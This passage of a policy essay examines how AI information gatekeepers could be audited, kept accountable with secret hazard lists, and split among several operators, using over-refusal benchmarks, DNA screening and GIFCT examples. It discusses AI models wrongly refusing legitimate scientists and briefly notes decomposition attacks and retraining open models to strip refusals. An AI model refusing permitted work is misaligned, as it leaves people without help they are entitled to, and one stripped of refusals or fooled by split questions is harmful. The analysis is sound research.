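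### Who appoints and pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The traditional answer is that a good reputation is worth more to an audit firm than any one client. Langenbucher doubts that this incentive will work well for AI audits. New firms have no reputation to lose and may win business by being lenient, while established ones may also sell consulting services to the companies they audit.

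Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are appointed matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the study changed several things at once, random assignment of auditors may not explain the whole effect.

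Illinois has chosen a weaker arrangement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first US state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits of companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

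The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but it can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected that the state might sometimes hold one.

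Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The audit checks whether a company has met the Act's requirements, including a duty to follow its own published framework for catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An auditor might therefore find that a company wasn't applying its safeguards against weapons questions, but would have no reason to examine whether those safeguards wrongly refused thousands of biologists.

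California has regulated the auditors themselves. According to CIO Dive, the governor signed two bills in September 2026. One covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the other creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

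The legislature weakened one rule. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, and from working where they have a conflict that could reasonably impair their independence. The registry may also be little used at first. A California State Assembly analysis of an early version of the bill defined a covered audit as one required by state statute, and few statutes yet require one.

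Langenbucher would have public bodies accredit AI auditors, as the EU does for the bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems. Those certifiers can't offer related consulting, and must be independent of both the company they assess and its competitors. Auditors would publish their methods and standards, and report each company's result as a score or certificate. Langenbucher opposes making them strictly liable for every mistake, because AI laws are still vague, and auditors who feared liability would recommend more caution than the law requires. For an information gatekeeper, that extra caution would probably mean more wrongful refusals.

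Auditors also need watching because they learn confidential information, and an auditor of a pathogen gatekeeper would learn secrets far more dangerous than a client's business plans. In Australia, a whistleblower alleged that KPMG staff had misused confidential information to bid for audit contracts. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026) reports that a government review found the firm had treated the complaint mainly as an employment matter. KPMG agreed not to bid for new federal work until February 2027.

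The safest arrangement for a shared gatekeeper would be for holders to pay into a common fund and for an outside body to assign the auditors and change them every few years. The operator and the rule-setter shouldn't choose the auditors, since honest auditors may have to criticise both.

### When nobody can publish the list

All these checks are harder if the rule itself contains dangerous information. A detailed list of mutations that help a virus spread, for example, would be useful to the people the gatekeeper is meant to stop.

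Computer security experts are generally suspicious of such secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy had everything except the key. Hall and colleagues explain that his view became standard because, although hiding a design can make an attack harder, designers who rely on secrecy tend to overestimate their safety, and outsiders can't find the flaws. Companies once confidently published "anonymised" customer data, and many took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in it.

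This argument has limits. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people can game a measure once they know it, and that security has no good equivalent of a system that becomes less useful just because its details are public. They also cite a comparison with biosecurity, where weaknesses are much harder to fix. A programmer can repair a software flaw before publishing it, but nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system in 90 days.

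A list of hazards also differs from Kerckhoffs's key because the owner can replace a stolen key, but a dangerous mutation stays dangerous after the list leaks. This is a good reason to keep particular entries secret, but not the rest of the gatekeeper. The public could still know who maintains the list, what qualifies an item for it, how the gatekeeper uses it and how a requester can appeal.

Export control already works partly in this way. De Mooy describes its public thresholds and secret assessment methods, and governments also publish lists of the pathogens they control. Since naming a virus is rarely hazardous, a rule-setter could publish the virus families and types of experiment that the rule covers, and withhold only the specific sequences and techniques.

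SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA, keeps much of its hazard database secret. It uses cryptography to compare an order with the database without revealing the order to its operators or the database to the customer. A customer whose order is refused therefore can't judge whether the matching entry belonged in the database.

Cleared reviewers could make that judgement. A small group of scientists from different institutions and countries could read the whole list, remove entries that are harmless or already widely known, and examine a sample of refusals. They would need the power to order changes. The group should include people who need the restricted information for their work, since reviewers from security agencies alone might see little harm in a refusal. Members could serve fixed terms and publish the number of times they disagreed, without giving details.

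The rule-setter could publish a fingerprint of the list on the day it took effect, so that the reviewers could later verify which version was in force. It would have to add a long random number to the list before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short list and check each guess against the published fingerprint.

Statistics can inform everyone else only if they measure the right thing. Before 2013, the US government reported how many applications for business records it made each year to a secret surveillance court, about 200 in 2012. Readers couldn't know that some of the resulting orders covered the phone records of millions of people, because the court had secretly interpreted the word "relevant" in the public law very broadly. In 2015, Congress required the government to release the court's significant opinions, at least in summary, and allowed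 outside lawyers to argue before the court.

A gatekeeper with a secret list should publish its interpretations of the public rule as well as its counts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the existence of a decision record should always be public, even if its content is secret, and that anything withheld should have a stated reason and period. Under that principle, whenever the rule-setter added entries to the list, it would announce how many there were, their broad category and when the reviewers would next examine them. It could publish the figures every three months instead of immediately, so that an addition just after a new scientific paper didn't reveal which result had prompted it.

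## Should there be one gatekeeper or several?

Holders could send all their requests through one gatekeeper, or each could run its own. Having several gatekeepers makes it much easier for a legitimate requester to get around a mistaken refusal, but it also gives a dangerous requester more chances to be approved. Which effect matters more depends on the information and on whether the gatekeepers make different mistakes.

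### The most permissive holder decides

Suppose four AI companies could each answer a question about altering a virus. Three refuse because they decide that answering is too dangerous, but the fourth answers because it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. The three refusals then don't keep the information from the requester.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens too often. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action that any of them could take alone. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them does so is

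P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in their estimates, p is about 16%, and with four people, P is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. In the 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was preventing public scrutiny.

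A refusal from one AI provider often won't stop a requester, because another provider's model may answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to 19 models in May 2026. The strictest model refused 94.6% of them and the most lenient 0.1%. Three models failed to refuse a separate set of prompts that the researchers thought any model should refuse. The researchers work for a company, and only a third of the 141 prompts were plainly harmless, so the figures don't show which models were right.

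A decomposition attack would also be easier, because the requester could send each part of the question to a different gatekeeper. A single gatekeeper could detect the pattern, but only if it kept a record of everyone's questions.

Holders of information could reduce the unilateralist's curse without merging. A holder who knows that others face the same choice can demand stronger evidence before releasing anything. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. However, an AI company that competes for customers has a reason not to be more cautious than its rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest a majority vote or deference to an institution, and a shared gatekeeper could be that institution.

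The usual objection is that people who act alone are sometimes right. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede in their 2016 paper that history doesn't clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is a good reason to keep any shared access restriction narrow. A ban on laboratory instructions for pandemic viruses would not have stopped Ellsberg, but a ban on embarrassing government documents would have.

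The curse also works in reverse when a release needs everyone's consent, because the most cautious party then decides. For example, one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If any holder could block a shared gatekeeper's rules, the gatekeeper would therefore refuse too much.

### One mistake reaches everyone

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models or data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies use the same service to screen job applications. It also summarises Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that a system which keeps rejecting the same people everywhere is unfair to them, even if it is accurate overall.

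Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this objection fails for jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, at least ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They accept that the result would differ if employers hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, because separate algorithms would then give each applicant more chances.

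Requests for information are like the second case. Answering one biologist doesn't use up the answer, so a second gatekeeper can help people the first one refused without taking anything from anyone else. The exclusion argument is therefore stronger for a shared gatekeeper than for a shared hiring algorithm.

Monoculture has some advantages for fairness. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find when one algorithm produces all the results. Monoculture can also reduce the advantage of people who have time to shop around. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which some people applied to one employer and others to as many as 30. Those who applied to the most employers were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who applied to one if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely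 if all the employers used the same model.

A single gatekeeper would also be easier to capture than several. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to tighten their control over AI with each security scare, and fears that intelligence agencies will end up in charge. He argues that once the important information is classified, those agencies can claim that only they are qualified to decide. He proposes dividing power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. If several companies ran gatekeepers, an agency that controlled one gatekeeper wouldn't control the rest, though a government with enough power over all the companies could still pressure each of them.

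### The arithmetic with four gatekeepers

To use invented numbers, suppose four gatekeepers each refuse 5% of legitimate requests and grant 2% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent.

A legitimate requester who tries all four gets nothing only if all four make a mistake:

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or about 0.0006%

With a single gatekeeper, 5% would get nothing. A harmful requester succeeds if at least one of the four makes a mistake:

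1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%

With a single gatekeeper, 2% would succeed. So having four almost eliminates the first problem but makes the second nearly four times as bad.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrongful release would do. Suppose a million people send requests and ten of them mean harm. Four gatekeepers would give about 50,000 fewer legitimate requesters a final refusal than one would, but would add about 0.6 wrongful releases. Four are better unless a wrongful release is more than about 87,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That ratio would be absurd for electricity readings, but a release that led to a pandemic could easily be that much worse than a refusal that delayed a biologist by an afternoon.

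The calculation overstates how well the four gatekeepers serve legitimate requesters, because it assumes that those requesters keep trying. Many will give up after one refusal, while somebody planning an attack probably won't. If legitimate requesters try only two gatekeepers, 0.25% of them get nothing.

The four gatekeepers might also share a model, a training set or a badly written rule, which would lead them to make some of the same mistakes. The next table keeps each gatekeeper's error rates the same and changes only the share of its mistakes that all four make together.

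| Share of mistakes in common | Legitimate requests that all four refuse | Harmful requests that at least one releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006% | 7.8% |
| One tenth | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Half | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| All | 5% | 2% |

When four gatekeepers share mistakes, the benefit and the added danger of having four both shrink at about the same rate. If all four share a tenth of their mistakes, about 90% of each remains, and if they share half, about half remains. But even a small overlap leaves many more legitimate requesters refused by all four. This happens to one in 200 if a tenth of the mistakes are shared, compared with one in 160,000 if the mistakes are independent.

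### Do different models make different mistakes?

Evidence suggests that AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. The most accurate models also made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

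In one simulation, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. When the employers used different language models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were unsuitable for the job.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in refusals directly, using harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all the prompts, so even unrelated refusals would have overlapped a good deal. Both models are also old now.

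If models did make independent mistakes, a shared gatekeeper could combine them and do better than any one. If it ran all four systems from the arithmetic above and refused any request that at least two of them flagged, it would wrongly refuse about 1.4% of legitimate requests and wrongly release about 0.003% of harmful ones. Both rates are lower than a single system's. Hedden and Raghavan argue more generally that one system that packages several algorithms can match or outperform them working separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a group that switches to one more accurate algorithm can still make worse decisions overall, so accuracy alone can't justify a simple monoculture.

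Combining models helps much less when their errors coincide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The study tested legal questions rather than access decisions, but a rule-setter should still measure how often its models fail together before paying for several.

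### A shared list of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its database holds hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of pictures, videos and texts. When a member company finds terrorist material on its platform, it can add the hash, and the other members can look for copies on theirs. Each member decides for itself what to do about a match.

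GIFCT's database controls what people can publish and find and doesn't handle individual requests, but it is a working example of several gatekeepers sharing a list. *Our Impact in 2024* puts the database's size at 408,000 distinct items. Seven companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, GitHub and Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

The member companies originally managed the database together, but GIFCT's own staff later took over (GIFCT, 2022). GIFCT has an Operating Board of technology companies and an Independent Advisory Committee with members from governments, universities and civil society (GIFCT, 2025). The companies run the organisation, and the committee can advise them.

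Outsiders can't easily check the entries because the database doesn't store the videos, and a hash doesn't show what the original video contained. In 2020, Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that no independent party could tell whether the companies were also blocking evidence of war crimes. A clip has the same hash whether a terrorist group posts it as propaganda or a human rights lawyer posts it as evidence.

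In 2020, the legal scholar evelyn douek called arrangements like this "content cartels". She worried that a few large companies' decisions could spread across the internet without anyone being clearly responsible for them. A small platform with no specialist staff may remove every match, so one company's mistake can spread to other platforms even though each is free to make its own decision.

In a 2021 human rights review commissioned by GIFCT itself, the consultancy BSR also warned that relying on the United Nations' list of terrorist groups had tilted the database towards Islamist material. GIFCT then widened its criteria to cover items such as attackers' manifestos. It later worked with START, a terrorism research centre, on recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent, and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to put them into practice during 2025. Those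 recommendations came several years after the first complaints about the database, so a shared list for AI gatekeepers would need outside inspection from the start.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA also share standards, but each decides on its own orders. Most large ones compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had a common screening protocol since 2009 and says its members account for about 80% of the industry's capacity.

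Two free tools divide the work differently. IBBIS, which also keeps the withheld protein files, offers the Common Mechanism, open-source software that a company can inspect and run on its own computers. It flags orders that need a closer look, and the company's staff decide. SecureDNA relies instead on a central, largely secret database, so companies that use it benefit from hazard information that nobody could safely publish.

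Either way, a refused customer can try another company. That may help a legitimate scientist, but the law does little to stop a dangerous customer from doing the same. In the United States, a 2024 framework directed scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

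Without a legal minimum, careful companies pay for screening and risk losing customers to competitors that don't screen. This is the clearest case for common rules, because no company can solve the problem by being stricter on its own.

The Microsoft researchers' redesigned proteins exposed similar blind spots in screening tools from different suppliers, so separate companies gave less protection than you would expect from their number. But because the companies were used to cooperating, one patch could protect many of them.

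### When anyone can download a model

An open model can't enforce its refusals as a gatekeeper, because anyone can download it. Its developers can train it to decline dangerous questions, but as Leicht points out, other people can retrain it to answer them. In the formula for the unilateralist's curse, if one holder is certain to release the information (p = 1), then the information is certain to get out (P = 1), however careful the other holders are.

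The delay before this happens seems to be short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December. Both estimates concern general ability, so the delay for a particular hazard could be longer, for instance if developers of open models left pathogen data out of training, or shorter for someone who trains an open model further on such data.

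A gatekeeper for closed models therefore mainly provides a delay. The delay is useful if somebody uses it to prepare, but the Microsoft team needed ten months to find and patch the gaps in DNA screening, longer than either estimate of the delay. So the AI company and the people responsible for the defence would have to start work before the closed model is released.

Open models matter much less for other information. No model can reveal a hospital's patient records or a household's meter readings if it never had access to them, so a gatekeeper for those remains useful no matter how good open models become. DNA screening also still helps, because someone who learned from an open model how to make a virus would still need materials. Rule-setters could reasonably put more effort into these gatekeepers and less into perfecting refusals that will be easy to avoid within a year.

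### Common minimum rules with separate operators

A compromise would have several operators make the decisions. They would all follow the same short list of minimum rules, and one appeal body would hear complaints about all the operators.

The minimum rules should cover only information whose release could cause severe and irreversible harm to people anywhere, since that is where the most permissive operator does the most damage. Operators could differ on everything else, and a person who was refused a summary of a news article could ask another operator's system. The rules could also list a few things that no operator may refuse, such as standard medical advice during an outbreak, because otherwise a common minimum would only push operators towards refusing more.

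The operators would still share any mistake in the list itself. A badly worded rule about viruses would stop the same biologists everywhere, even if the operators used different models. Operators should therefore test their gatekeepers on the same set of legitimate requests and publish the share that all of them refuse, along with their separate error rates. In the four-gatekeeper example, each operator's error rate is 5% in every row of the table, so only the joint figure shows whether a refused person has a real alternative.

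A shared appeal body would see complaints from all the operators, so it could find such mistakes sooner than any one of them. It would also be cheaper than four separate bodies and could build a consistent set of decisions on hard cases. But it would bring back some of the risks of a single gatekeeper, because a government or an industry that captured it would influence every operator. Fixed terms for its members and money from a common fund would reduce that risk but not remove it.

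The appeal body's rulings to release information could bind fewer operators than its rulings to withhold it. If the body finds that an operator wrongly refused a scientist, only that operator needs to release the information, and the others can keep their own policies. A ruling that something is too dangerous to release under the minimum rules has to bind every operator, or the requester will ask the next one. Because such a ruling leaves the requester with no alternative, it should need a larger majority and expire unless the body renews it.

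This arrangement can't bind a country or a developer that stays outside it. It would work best where a few organisations hold the information or control the materials, as with patient records and synthetic DNA, and worst for information people can already get from an open model.
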